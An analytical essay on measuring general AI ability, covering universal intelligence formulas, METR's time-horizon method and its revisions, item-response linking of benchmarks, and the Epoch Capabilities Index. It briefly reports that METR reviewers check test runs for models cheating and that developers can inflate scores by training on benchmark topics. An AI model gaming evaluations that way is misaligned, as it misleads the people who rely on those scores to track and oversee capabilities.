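A program that is short on one machine may be long on another, because each machine has its own basic instructions. Suppose, unrealistically, that only two environments exist, a maze and a card game. On machine A, the program for the maze is 10 bits long and the program for the card game is 20 bits long. On machine B, the lengths are reversed. Agent X scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game, and agent Y scores the reverse.

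| | Score on machine A | Score on machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 0.000879 | 0.0000985 |
| Agent Y | 0.0000985 | 0.000879 |

A 10-bit change in program length alters an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. As a result, agent X is about nine times as intelligent as agent Y on machine A but about one-ninth as intelligent on machine B, although neither agent has changed.

Under a well-known theorem, program lengths on any two reference machines can differ by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of the program that makes one machine imitate the other. In many uses of Kolmogorov complexity this difference hardly matters, because the programs of interest are far longer. In Legg and Hutter's formula, however, the length is an exponent. If the imitation program is 100 bits long (about 13 characters of text), an environment's weight can change by a factor of 2^100, or about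 10^30.

Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) how strongly scores can depend on the choice of reference machine. They studied AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which by construction achieves the highest possible score on a given reference machine. They then designed machines that give most of the weight to environments where the agent earns some reward as long as it sticks to one particular way of behaving, and none ever again once it departs from it. An AIXI built for such a machine never departs, because every experiment looks too dangerous. By picking a bad enough way of behaving, they could push its score on an ordinary machine almost down to the minimum. They also showed that for any fixed behaviour a computer can carry out, some machine gives it a score close to the maximum. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

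These machines are contrived, and a defender could insist on a natural one with a few simple instructions, but nobody has found a test of naturalness that settles which machine to use. A committee could still pick one by vote, much as metrologists picked caesium to define the second, but the vote would decide part of the result. Changing the reference machine can change which of two agents ranks as more intelligent, whereas choosing a different atom would not have changed which of two events lasted longer.

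### Drawing environments at random

Legg and Joel Veness made the formula usable in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They used a programming language with only a handful of instructions as the reference machine and generated programs in it at random, with shorter programs more likely to come up. Each program served as an environment for an agent, and the agent's score was its average reward. The random sampling gives the environments roughly the right weights, so there is no need to search for the shortest programs. They tested several simple learning agents, and the more sophisticated ones generally did better, as expected.

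Their test is effectively a generator, so developers could train on its output. Its environments also have little to do with what an engineering director wants to know. Simulating a realistic software project takes a program of at least hundreds of thousands of bits, so that environment would have a weight of 2^(−100,000) or less and add nothing measurable to the score. Supporters can answer that an agent that learns quickly in thousands of small, strange worlds will probably also learn to program. That may be true, but somebody would have to test such agents on programming tasks to find out.

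### Efficiency instead of skill

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, objected to measuring skill at all. A developer can buy skill at nearly any task with enough training data or enough hand-written rules, as in the case of the ten million practice problems. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights and averages, the measure for each task is

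efficiency = generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

*Priors* are the relevant knowledge the system had at the start, and *experience* is the relevant information it received while learning. *Generalization difficulty* is high when the test situations differ so much from the practice ones that a solution to the practice problems helps little. A person who learns a puzzle from three examples therefore scores far above a program that needed ten million, even if both solve 90 per cent of new puzzles.

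Practice on a public generator lowers the result, because every practice problem adds to the experience in the denominator. But evaluators can only calculate the denominator if they know what the system trained on, and for commercial models they usually don't. Chollet also measures every quantity in the fraction by the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can calculate exactly and which again depend on a reference machine. And somebody has to choose the "scope" of tasks to average over. Chollet wanted a scope close to human abilities, and proposed tasks that need only the basic knowledge of objects, numbers and space that people have from early childhood.

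To put the definition into practice, Chollet created a benchmark with a fixed list of 1,000 coloured-grid puzzles, 200 of them secret. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A harder second version of the benchmark followed in 2025.

### Minutes of human work

The second candidate, the *time horizon*, is expressed in familiar units of time. METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model has an even chance of completing. METR stresses in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this is not how long a model can work alone. Models are typically several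 times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR obtains a horizon in four steps:

1. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of 1 hour and 4 hours is 2 hours, the square root of 1 × 4.)
2. It runs the model on each task six times or more, and a program marks each run as a pass or a fail. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model cheated.
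3. It fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The curve is a *logistic* one, which falls smoothly from nearly 1 for very short tasks to nearly 0 for very long ones. If p is the chance of success on a task of length t, then

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

The left-hand side is the odds of success. When t equals h, the odds are even, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. The slope β shows how quickly the odds worsen as tasks get longer. For any other success rate p, METR (2026) gives the horizon as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80 per cent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

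In March 2026 the model with the longest horizon was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's figures imply that β was about 0.6. With h = 12 hours, the fitted curve gives these success rates:

| Length of task for a person | Odds of success | Success rate, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 11.7 to 1 | 92 |
| 71 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80 |
| 3 hours | 2.3 to 1 | 70 |
| 12 hours | 1 to 1 | 50 |
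| 48 hours | 0.44 to 1 | 30 |

A model with a 12-hour horizon therefore has an 80 per cent horizon of little more than an hour, which matters to anyone who wants dependable work. The last row is an extrapolation, because no task in the suite took longer than about 30 hours.

GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, was about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50 per cent therefore reflects differences between tasks at least as much as inconsistency on the same task.

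### Whose minutes, on which tasks?

The minute is a reliable unit because it is 60 seconds, and the second is defined using caesium atoms. The difficulty is deciding how many minutes a task takes and which tasks to count.

The people METR timed had on average about five years of relevant experience, and most had attended leading universities. Like newly hired contractors, they had no background knowledge of each task, and METR thinks their times are probably longer than those of an expert who already knows the project. Times also vary widely from person to person. METR estimates that 80 per cent of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length.

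*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no usable measurement of how long people take on 29 per cent of its tasks. For these, METR relies on expert estimates, about 80 per cent of which fall within a factor of four of the true time. Measured times are scarcest for the longest tasks, which matter most for new models. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more.

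Nguyen and Fithian also define the horizon formally. A model's success curve gives its chance of succeeding on a task of length t, averaged over all tasks of that length in a distribution D. The horizon is the value of t at which this curve equals 0.5. The definition depends on D, but nobody has specified D, so in practice it is whatever METR's suite contains.

### What happened when the tasks changed

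METR's first suite had 170 tasks. According to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR then added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, making a second suite of 228. It also changed the software it used to run the tests, which made little difference. The table gives the horizons of six models on both suites, in minutes.

| Model | First suite | Second suite | Change, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35 |
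| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11 |

The models were the same, and so were most of the tasks. METR points out that the new values generally lie within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals were very wide. The interval for GPT-5 on the first suite ran from 68 to 281 minutes.

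The revision of METR's suite stretched some parts of the scale and squeezed others, which changed the ratios between models' horizons. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the later GPT-4 version on the first suite and 59 times on the second. The change to the ohm in 1948 left such ratios alone, so a coil with twice the resistance of another still had twice the resistance. METR's revision also shortened the estimated doubling time of horizons since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the pool "without having a rigid selection criteria".

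Models soon outgrew the second suite too. In May 2026 METR added a measurement for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that it could not rely on values above 16 hours. A further revision followed on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite contains much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for figures that put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one working week, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months.

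The models did worse on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The figure of a working week therefore applies to tasks with checkable answers, and it doesn't show whether a model can choose a good research question.

### One model, several horizons

Even with the same tasks and test runs, the horizon depends on how METR analyses them. In its March 2026 analysis, METR tried many alternative methods, and the results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how much the horizon varies.

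| Analysis | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Corrected for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The second row credits the model with successes it did not have, yet the model's 50 per cent horizon falls by three hours. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks. When a strong model does fail a few, the fit can only accommodate them by making the whole curve shallower, so it crosses 50 per cent at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which shortens the 50 per cent horizon but nearly doubles the 80 per cent horizon, to over two hours. In an earlier note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) mentions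 a similar effect, in which a model that improves on hard tasks can get a shorter 80 per cent horizon. A measure of ability ought not to fall when performance improves. METR found that using one common slope for all models predicted unseen results better than fitting a slope for each.

The correction for noise accounts for the greater likelihood that extreme estimates of task length are overestimates. METR added noise to the human times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. It considers the result very uncertain.

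The last two rows depend on a handful of tasks. About 15 per cent of the suite is public, including five long machine-learning tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on four of these, including one where the success rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks and suspects that the model was just good at that kind of optimisation problem. If so, a few tasks that suited the model added nearly five hours to its horizon.

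*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's 95 per cent interval for this model as 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wider than all these differences. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the figure of 12 hours literally.

The best defence of the method is that the trend is more robust than the individual horizons. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. But no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10 per cent. At one doubling every 131 days, a factor of 2.3 amounts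 to about five months of progress, which may be an acceptable error for a forecaster who wants to know roughly when models will reach some level.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four different growth curves to the same data. All four fit the past results equally well, but their forecasts diverge sharply.

### Equal steps on the clock

Nguyen and Fithian used METR's 228 tasks and 26 models to test whether a doubling of the horizon represents the same amount of progress whether the horizon is short or long. They estimated each task's difficulty for the models from the pattern of passes and fails, then compared it with the time the task took people.

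Tasks that take people longer were generally harder for models, but difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some models of the GPT-4 era probably advanced through this range, where a small gain in ability produced a much longer horizon.

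Equal steps in human time are therefore not equal steps in difficulty, just as equal steps on a mercury thermometer are not equal on an alcohol one. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there may be other flat stretches, since there is no reason to expect the pattern to continue for tasks longer than a day. They propose publishing the relation between human time and difficulty alongside the horizons, so that readers can see where the scale is uneven.

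Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that AI ability has no good scale of this kind. A degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature, but nobody has shown that an extra benchmark point or doubling of a time horizon always represents the same difference in ability. On this view, scores can rank models, as the Rockwell test ranks steels by hardness, but they can't show whether progress is speeding up.

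### Ability and the four conditions

A constant can serve as the basis of a unit if it is the same everywhere, a tested theory links it to the quantity people care about, independent methods agree on it, and the thing measured can't alter it. Universal intelligence does well only on the last condition. Training a model cannot change the set of computable environments or their weights, though it can spoil a particular test drawn from them. The time horizon does worse on this condition. Most of METR's tasks are private, but *How to game the METR plot* notes that their topics are public and that the first suite had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours. A company that trained on those topics could lengthen its model's horizon considerably, perhaps without meaning to. The human completion times that define the horizon can also change. Programmers who use AI tools finish many jobs sooner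 than they used to, so the same task might count as shorter if METR timed people again in 2030 with their usual tools.

Neither candidate definition ensures that different laboratories would get the same result. Two laboratories with different reference machines would assign different intelligence scores to the same agent, and might rank agents differently. A second laboratory that had only the written definition of the time horizon would have to create its own tasks and hire its own people. Even METR changed one of its readings by 57 per cent while using the same methods and many of the same tasks.

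Josephson voltages rest on a well-tested theory, but no theory explains why tasks that take people longer should be harder for language models. Among METR's software tasks, the longer ones do tend to be harder for models, but Nguyen and Fithian cite studies in which the connection was weak, one on understanding videos and another on a broad range of economically useful work. Nobody has established that universal intelligence, defined as average reward in randomly written programs, predicts success at anything people need done.

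The time horizon has some support from independent methods. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, such as mathematics and driving, but with very different horizons. It expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The fields therefore share a similar rate of progress, but that does not give a unit of ability. Voltage standards would be useless if they all showed voltages rising but differed a thousandfold in the values they gave.

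### One quantity or many?

The candidates may have failed because the field is young. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) compares present AI evaluation to a "wild-west" of practices whose results nobody can compare, and calls for a formal theory of measurement that would combine metrology, the statistical methods of psychological testing, and a branch of mathematics called the *representational theory of measurement*. In this branch, measuring means assigning numbers to objects so that relations among the numbers match relations among the objects. Length can be measured in this sense. If table A is at least as long as table B, and B is at least as long as C, then A is at least as long as C, so the tables can be put in order. Laying tables end to end corresponds to adding their lengths, which gives meaning to "twice as long".

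For AI, the relation would be something like "is at least as capable as". Whether it behaves like "is at least as long as" is a factual question, and the answer can be no. Suppose that three models rank as follows in three subjects:

| | Programming | Biology | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Model B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Model C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Model A beats model B in two of three subjects, B beats model C in two, and C beats A in two. If "more capable" means "better at most subjects", the ranking is circular, and no set of scores can represent it. Averaging the models' marks would produce an order, but somebody would have to decide how much law counts relative to biology.

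Perrier recognises these difficulties. AI's many attributes overlap and often lack good definitions. Systems change as developers retrain them, and evaluators must infer most of what they want to know from indirect signs. Performance also varies with context, so competence in one domain may not carry over to another. Perrier sets out a programme but does not yet offer a scale. Perrier would also count it as progress to prove that some attribute cannot be measured on any scale, because people would then know what they cannot expect to control.

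Others think it is a mistake to look for one quantity. METR itself describes AI abilities as "jagged" compared with human ones. On this view, asking for a model's general ability is like asking for a machine's general performance without saying whether it has to lift, cut or fly. Ability also depends on context. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* recommends that evaluators state the system's identity, settings, tools and compute budget, which implies that the ability belongs to the whole setup rather than to the model alone.

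The argument for treating ability as a single quantity is that circles like the one in the table seem to be rare. Models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on others, which lets researchers fit a common scale to many tests. But a correlation among today's models does not define the quantity. If developers began to train specialised models, the abilities could stop correlating, whereas the electron's charge does not depend on which electrical devices people build.

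### The verdict on premise 4

Premise 4 is true of narrow abilities with exact rules, such as sorting a list or multiplying numbers. For general ability, it is true only in the sense that there are formulas that name no test items. Legg and Hutter's formula is one, but it gives no number until someone chooses a reference machine, and that choice can reverse which of two agents ranks higher. The numbers from METR's definition depend on the tasks in its suite and the people it timed.

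Better wording cannot remove the choice of tasks, because any measure of general ability has to combine results from different tasks and give each one a weight. A fixed benchmark does this openly, by including some items and leaving others out. Legg and Hutter do it through program length, Chollet through the scope and METR through the distribution D. Weighting every conceivable task equally would not avoid the choice, since a family of mathematical results known as the *no-free-lunch theorems* shows that all learning methods then do equally well on average. The definition of the volt needs no such weights, because a coulomb of charge is the same in a battery as in a bolt of lightning.

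The practical way to measure an ability such as programming is therefore to specify which tasks count and test a sample of them. Samples eventually stop being useful, as METR's has twice in under two years, so evaluators who want to track progress for longer need a way to relate results from one sample to the next.

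## Keeping one scale as benchmarks are replaced

A model that gets 50 per cent on a new programming test may be better than one that got 80 per cent on the old test. To keep a continuous record, evaluators have to work out how much harder the new test is. School examiners have a similar problem when they set a new paper each year but want a grade to mean the same thing. Their methods also work for AI benchmarks, though leaked items make the comparison less reliable.

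### Ability minus difficulty

*Item response theory*, a family of statistical models from educational testing, explains each answer by the ability of whoever gives it and the difficulty of the question. In the simplest version, a model with ability θ passes an item of difficulty b with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

so it has an even chance when ability equals difficulty. The formula becomes simpler with the odds, P / (1 − P), in place of the probability. Taking the natural logarithm gives the *log-odds*:

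ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

Making an item one unit harder lowers every model's log-odds of answering it correctly by one. The drop in percentage points depends on where the model starts. A model with a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly falls to 27 per cent, while one at 99 per cent falls only to 97.

Only the difference between a model's ability, θ, and an item's difficulty, b, affects the prediction. If one group of models takes an old test and a different group takes a new one, higher scores could mean better models or easier items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), for example, compares 66 models from before November 2023 on the academic test MMLU with 72 from after June 2024 on MMLU-Pro, which its makers designed to be harder. The later group scored higher overall, but we can't tell from the totals how much of this was due to ability.

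*Linking* puts the old and new tests on one scale using something they have in common. Evaluators can include some old items in the new test, or run some of the same models on both. School examiners have difficulty using the same pupils for both tests because pupils keep learning in between, whereas a model can stay unchanged if its owner keeps it available.

### A worked link

Suppose that models A and B take both tests. For simplicity, treat all the items in a test as equally difficult.

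| | Old test, per cent | Log-odds | New test, per cent | Log-odds | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 1.39 | 50 | 0.00 | 1.39 |
| Model B | 60 | 0.41 | 27 | −0.99 | 1.40 |

The new test is about 1.39 log-odds units harder, so a model's odds of passing an item are four times as high on the old test. Model C takes only the new test and scores 70 per cent, or 0.85 in log-odds. Adding 1.39 gives 2.24, so C would have scored about 90 per cent on the old test. Adding the roughly 30 percentage points that A and B each lost would instead have given C 100 per cent.

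The shifts for A and B agree because the new test separates the two models as sharply as the old one did. When tests differ in how sharply they separate models, evaluators give each test a *slope*, α, and the log-odds become α(θ − b). They then need more than two shared models, because some pair of slopes will fit two models' scores perfectly whether or not the formula is right.

Chance also affects the link. The standard error of a log-odds value from n items is 1 / √(nP(1 − P)). With 500 items in each test, the average shift in the example has a standard error of about 0.1, enough to move C's predicted score by about one point. The error is much larger near the ends of the scale, so a saturated test is hard to link to its replacement. On 500 items, the standard error in log-odds is 0.09 at a score of 50 per cent and 0.32 at 98 per cent.

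### What leaked items do to the link

Suppose A and B have both memorised a fifth of the old test. The leakage formula then gives them scores of 84 and 68 per cent instead of 80 and 60. The new test has not leaked, so their scores on it are still 50 and 27.

The average shift is now 1.70 instead of 1.39, which makes the new test look harder than it is. The evaluator concludes that C would have scored 93 per cent on the old test. Although C has memorised nothing, the error in the link raises its rating and the rating of every later model that takes only the new test.

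The separate shifts for A and B are 1.66 and 1.75. On tests of this length, chance alone would often produce a gap that large, so the evaluator has no reason to suspect a problem. Comparing the two models with each other can't reveal a leak that affected both, just as comparing two coils can't reveal that they have drifted together.

The errors build up if evaluators replace benchmarks repeatedly. Suppose they do so five times, each time after a fifth of the items have leaked. Each link adds about 0.31, for a total of about 1.55, so a model that would score 50 per cent on the first test would seem able to score 82 per cent. Random errors build up more slowly because they partly cancel. If each link has a standard error of 0.1, five independent links have a combined standard error of only 0.22. The American volt had the same kind of one-way error because failing cells always lost voltage.

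Models that finished training before the old test came out would give a clean link between the old and new tests. But they may be too weak to pass more than a few items on the new test, which would give the link a large random error. Evaluators can avoid this by introducing the replacement early, while the old test is still sound and the same models get middling scores on both.

### Thirty-eight benchmarks on one scale

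Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 38 benchmarks at once. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models, less than a fifth of the possible pairings. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the logistic function used above, C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A computer adjusts all these numbers together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. The formula contains no dates, and no information about how much computing power went into training a model.

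The data don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit. Ho and colleagues set both by assigning WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Recent models would get nearly everything on WinoGrande right, and early ones would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The scale connects the two benchmarks through others of intermediate difficulty and models tested on several of them.

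On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 of 2.09 and GPT-5 of 2.65. The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The rate seemed to nearly double in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when the researchers simulated data with steady progress, they still detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average, so this result alone is weak evidence that progress sped up.

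The formula predicts scores well on most of the benchmarks that many models have taken, but some models deviate from it systematically. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Linking these two benchmarks using only Claude models would therefore make GeoBench look harder than linking them using only Gemini models.

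Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. The weights are also partly accidental, because a benchmark split into two similar halves would count twice, even with the same answers. Many of the scores came from other organisations, which did not all use the same scaffold.

### Two models that fix the scale

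The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a regularly updated version of this scale. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it includes 41 benchmarks. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) describes a November 2026 change to the statistics that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Each model now gets a range of plausible values instead of a single best fit. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 per cent to be included.

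Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows how much the slopes matter by comparing WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the ARC-AGI grid puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 points on that scale to go from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is better at separating models near its difficulty, but it saturates sooner.

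Two named models fix the scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is always 130 and GPT-5 is always 150. If C is a model's capability before scaling, and the subscripts S and G stand for Sonnet and GPT-5, then

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_S) / (C_G − C_S)

Two fixed points set the ECI's scale, just as the freezing and boiling points of water set a thermometer's. But the ECI's points are specific companies' products, so it is closer to an artefact standard than to one defined by a procedure.

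The ECI fixes Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Suppose that Sonnet's capability before scaling is 0, GPT-5's is 2 and a newer model's is 3, which gives the newer model an ECI of 160. If further benchmark results then lower the estimate for GPT-5 to 1.9, GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition and the newer model rises to 161.6, even though it has answered no more questions. Similarly, if the prototype kilogram lost mass, its official copies could gain mass on paper, because the prototype was one kilogram by definition. Since the scores of the two fixed models have no uncertainty by definition, the interval given for any other model describes only its position relative to them.

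Epoch AI acknowledges that a model's value may shift slightly even if its own results have not changed. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a rough plan to keep two values fixed as new benchmarks are added, though Epoch AI now says it may revisit those two values.

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The linearity comes from the logistic formula rather than separate evidence about ability, and a different curve could space the same models differently. Leaked items also remain a problem, and Epoch AI warns that the index overrates models whose developers have optimised them for benchmarks. Such optimisation may be more common among models with downloadable weights.

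### Anthropic's version of the index

Another possible scale is *pretraining loss*, which doesn't require a list of questions. It measures how poorly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so a lower value is better. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures since GPT-3.5. Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

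Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied the following month. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. The article therefore shows trends in a capability index as well as in loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary in Japanese, labels this index AECI and gives some of its values:

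| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but ranks third on the index. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Companies also measure loss with their own software, so they can compare the slopes of their loss curves but not the loss values.

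AECI is presumably the "internal fork of ECI" mentioned in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic corrected that document a day after publishing it, to distinguish its own version of the index from the public one. The method description *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that Anthropic's version links both internal and external benchmarks.

The two versions differ slightly. Both put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, and Epoch AI's value for o1, 142.7, is almost the same as Anthropic's. But Epoch AI's value for o3, 147.1, is lower than Anthropic's, so the step from o1 to o3 is 4.4 points on Epoch AI's index and 6.5 on Anthropic's. Anyone quoting a model's value should say which index it comes from.

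### Pools that keep changing

Some benchmarks replace their items regularly instead of waiting for them to leak. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records their release dates, so an evaluator can test a model only on problems newer than its training data. LiveBench takes questions from recent material in several subjects and changes part of its pool with each release.

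Models' scores are directly comparable if they all take the same set of new items, but scores from different dates are not, because one season's problems may be harder than another's. Suppose a model that finished training in January scores 60 per cent on contest problems from the spring and 52 per cent on those from the autumn. The model has not changed and can't have seen either set, so unless the difference is due to chance, the autumn problems are harder by 0.33 in log-odds. A newer model that scores 60 per cent on the autumn problems would have scored about 67.5 per cent on the spring ones. Without the January model's autumn score, the evaluator would have concluded from the two scores of 60 per cent that there had been no progress.

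The evaluator can't simply run the newer model on the spring problems, because they may have been in its training data. Using several models from January would give a more reliable estimate of the shift than using one. After a few years, these models may fail almost every new problem, and newer models would then have to be used to link the sets of problems.

Ho and colleagues list LiveBench as a single benchmark with one difficulty. If a later release was harder, models tested on it would appear less capable than they were. Giving each release its own difficulty would avoid this, but each release would then need enough models in common with the others to link them.

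### Does a procedure prevent drift?

Premise 5 of the argument from precedent is that a benchmark specified by a procedure would resist drift as well as contamination. A generator that never changes does keep its difficulty constant, because the same program will draw from the same population of items in 2030 as in 2026. A score of 70 per cent on ten-digit multiplication will still mean what it means now.

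When a test of a broad ability such as reasoning uses an unchanging problem generator, developers can train on it. Evaluators therefore have to keep adding new problems, which can vary in difficulty. For example, LiveCodeBench can keep the same rule about using recent contest problems for years while contest organizers make the problems harder.

On drift, premise 5 is true of fixed generators for narrow abilities but false of refreshed pools. The written rules for a refreshed pool don't keep the scale steady, so evaluators have to do it by running particular models on successive sets of items, much as laboratories maintained the volt with particular cells.

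### Keeping the items secret

An alternative is for a custodian to keep a fixed list of test items secret, run every model on them and publish only the scores. METR keeps most of its tasks private, and Chollet kept 200 of his grid puzzles secret.

Such a custodian could manage the pool much as the Bureau of Standards managed its coils and cells, owning more items than one test needs and rotating them. Each test of a commercial model exposes the items to whoever hosts the model, so the custodian would want to use each item only once. A pool of 5,000 items would then supply ten tests of 500. To link the tests, however, the custodian would have to use some items twice or run some of the same models on different tests.

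The custodian could remove an item that suddenly became much easier relative to the others, just as the Bureau discarded suspect cells. Suppose 20 new models should each have a 30 per cent chance of passing an item, given their abilities, but 16 of them pass. If the results were independent, chance would produce at least that many passes about six times in a million. A leak is the obvious explanation, but the models may all have learned the skill that the item tests. A custodian who removed every item that became easier would also discard evidence of real progress.

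If the whole pool leaked at the same rate, no item would stand out. The custodian would then need an outside check, such as a set of items written by people who had never seen the pool. GSM1k provided an outside check for GSM8K, as the Bureau's new cells of 1925 had for its old cells.

When test items are secret, outsiders can't repeat the measurement or check whether the marking is sound. The national laboratories mostly avoided this problem, because a customer could send a cell to Washington and then have another laboratory test it too. Aggarwal and Hu could look for faulty items in SWE-bench Verified only because the items were public.

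The custodian also decides whose models to test and when, which matters most to small developers with no influence over the custodian. Somebody has to pay for the work. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the ECI, and some of its staff helped write it. Epoch AI states that the index is its own independent product, to which it holds full rights. The code is public, so outsiders can repeat the calculation, which they could not do with a secret test.

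### Publishing results item by item

A benchmark's total score leaves out most of the information evaluators need to maintain it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that developers should normally publish the result for each item, including the item, the exact input to the model, the model's settings, its response and the score. Developers already produce this information whenever they run a benchmark, but usually discard it once they have the total.

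To show that this is practical, the researchers built OpenEval, a collection of 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. Each dataset includes responses from between 11 and 252 models. OpenEval stores each original item separately from the version the model received, so later users can tell whether two evaluators asked the same thing.

With item-level results, evaluators can estimate a difficulty for each item instead of one for the whole benchmark, as Nguyen and Fithian did for METR's tasks. Splitting a benchmark in two would then no longer double its weight. Evaluators could also choose linking items that show no sign of leakage, and they could recalculate old scores if they found a faulty item. Outsiders could not recalculate scores this way after OpenAI's audits.

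Publishing the questions would make them available to anyone collecting training data. A custodian could instead publish a table of passes and failures, with each question identified by a code number, and release each question when it leaves the pool. The table would let outsiders check the links and look for questions that had suddenly become easier. They could not judge whether a question was fair until it was retired, but they could then correct the record.

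### Replacing a benchmark the way metrologists replaced the volt

The 1948 change of units caused little trouble, partly because users knew the ratios and the date in advance and for a year received certificates with values in both systems. Benchmark makers seldom prepare users in this way. Artificial Analysis's switch to DeepSWE, for example, immediately reversed the order of two agents.

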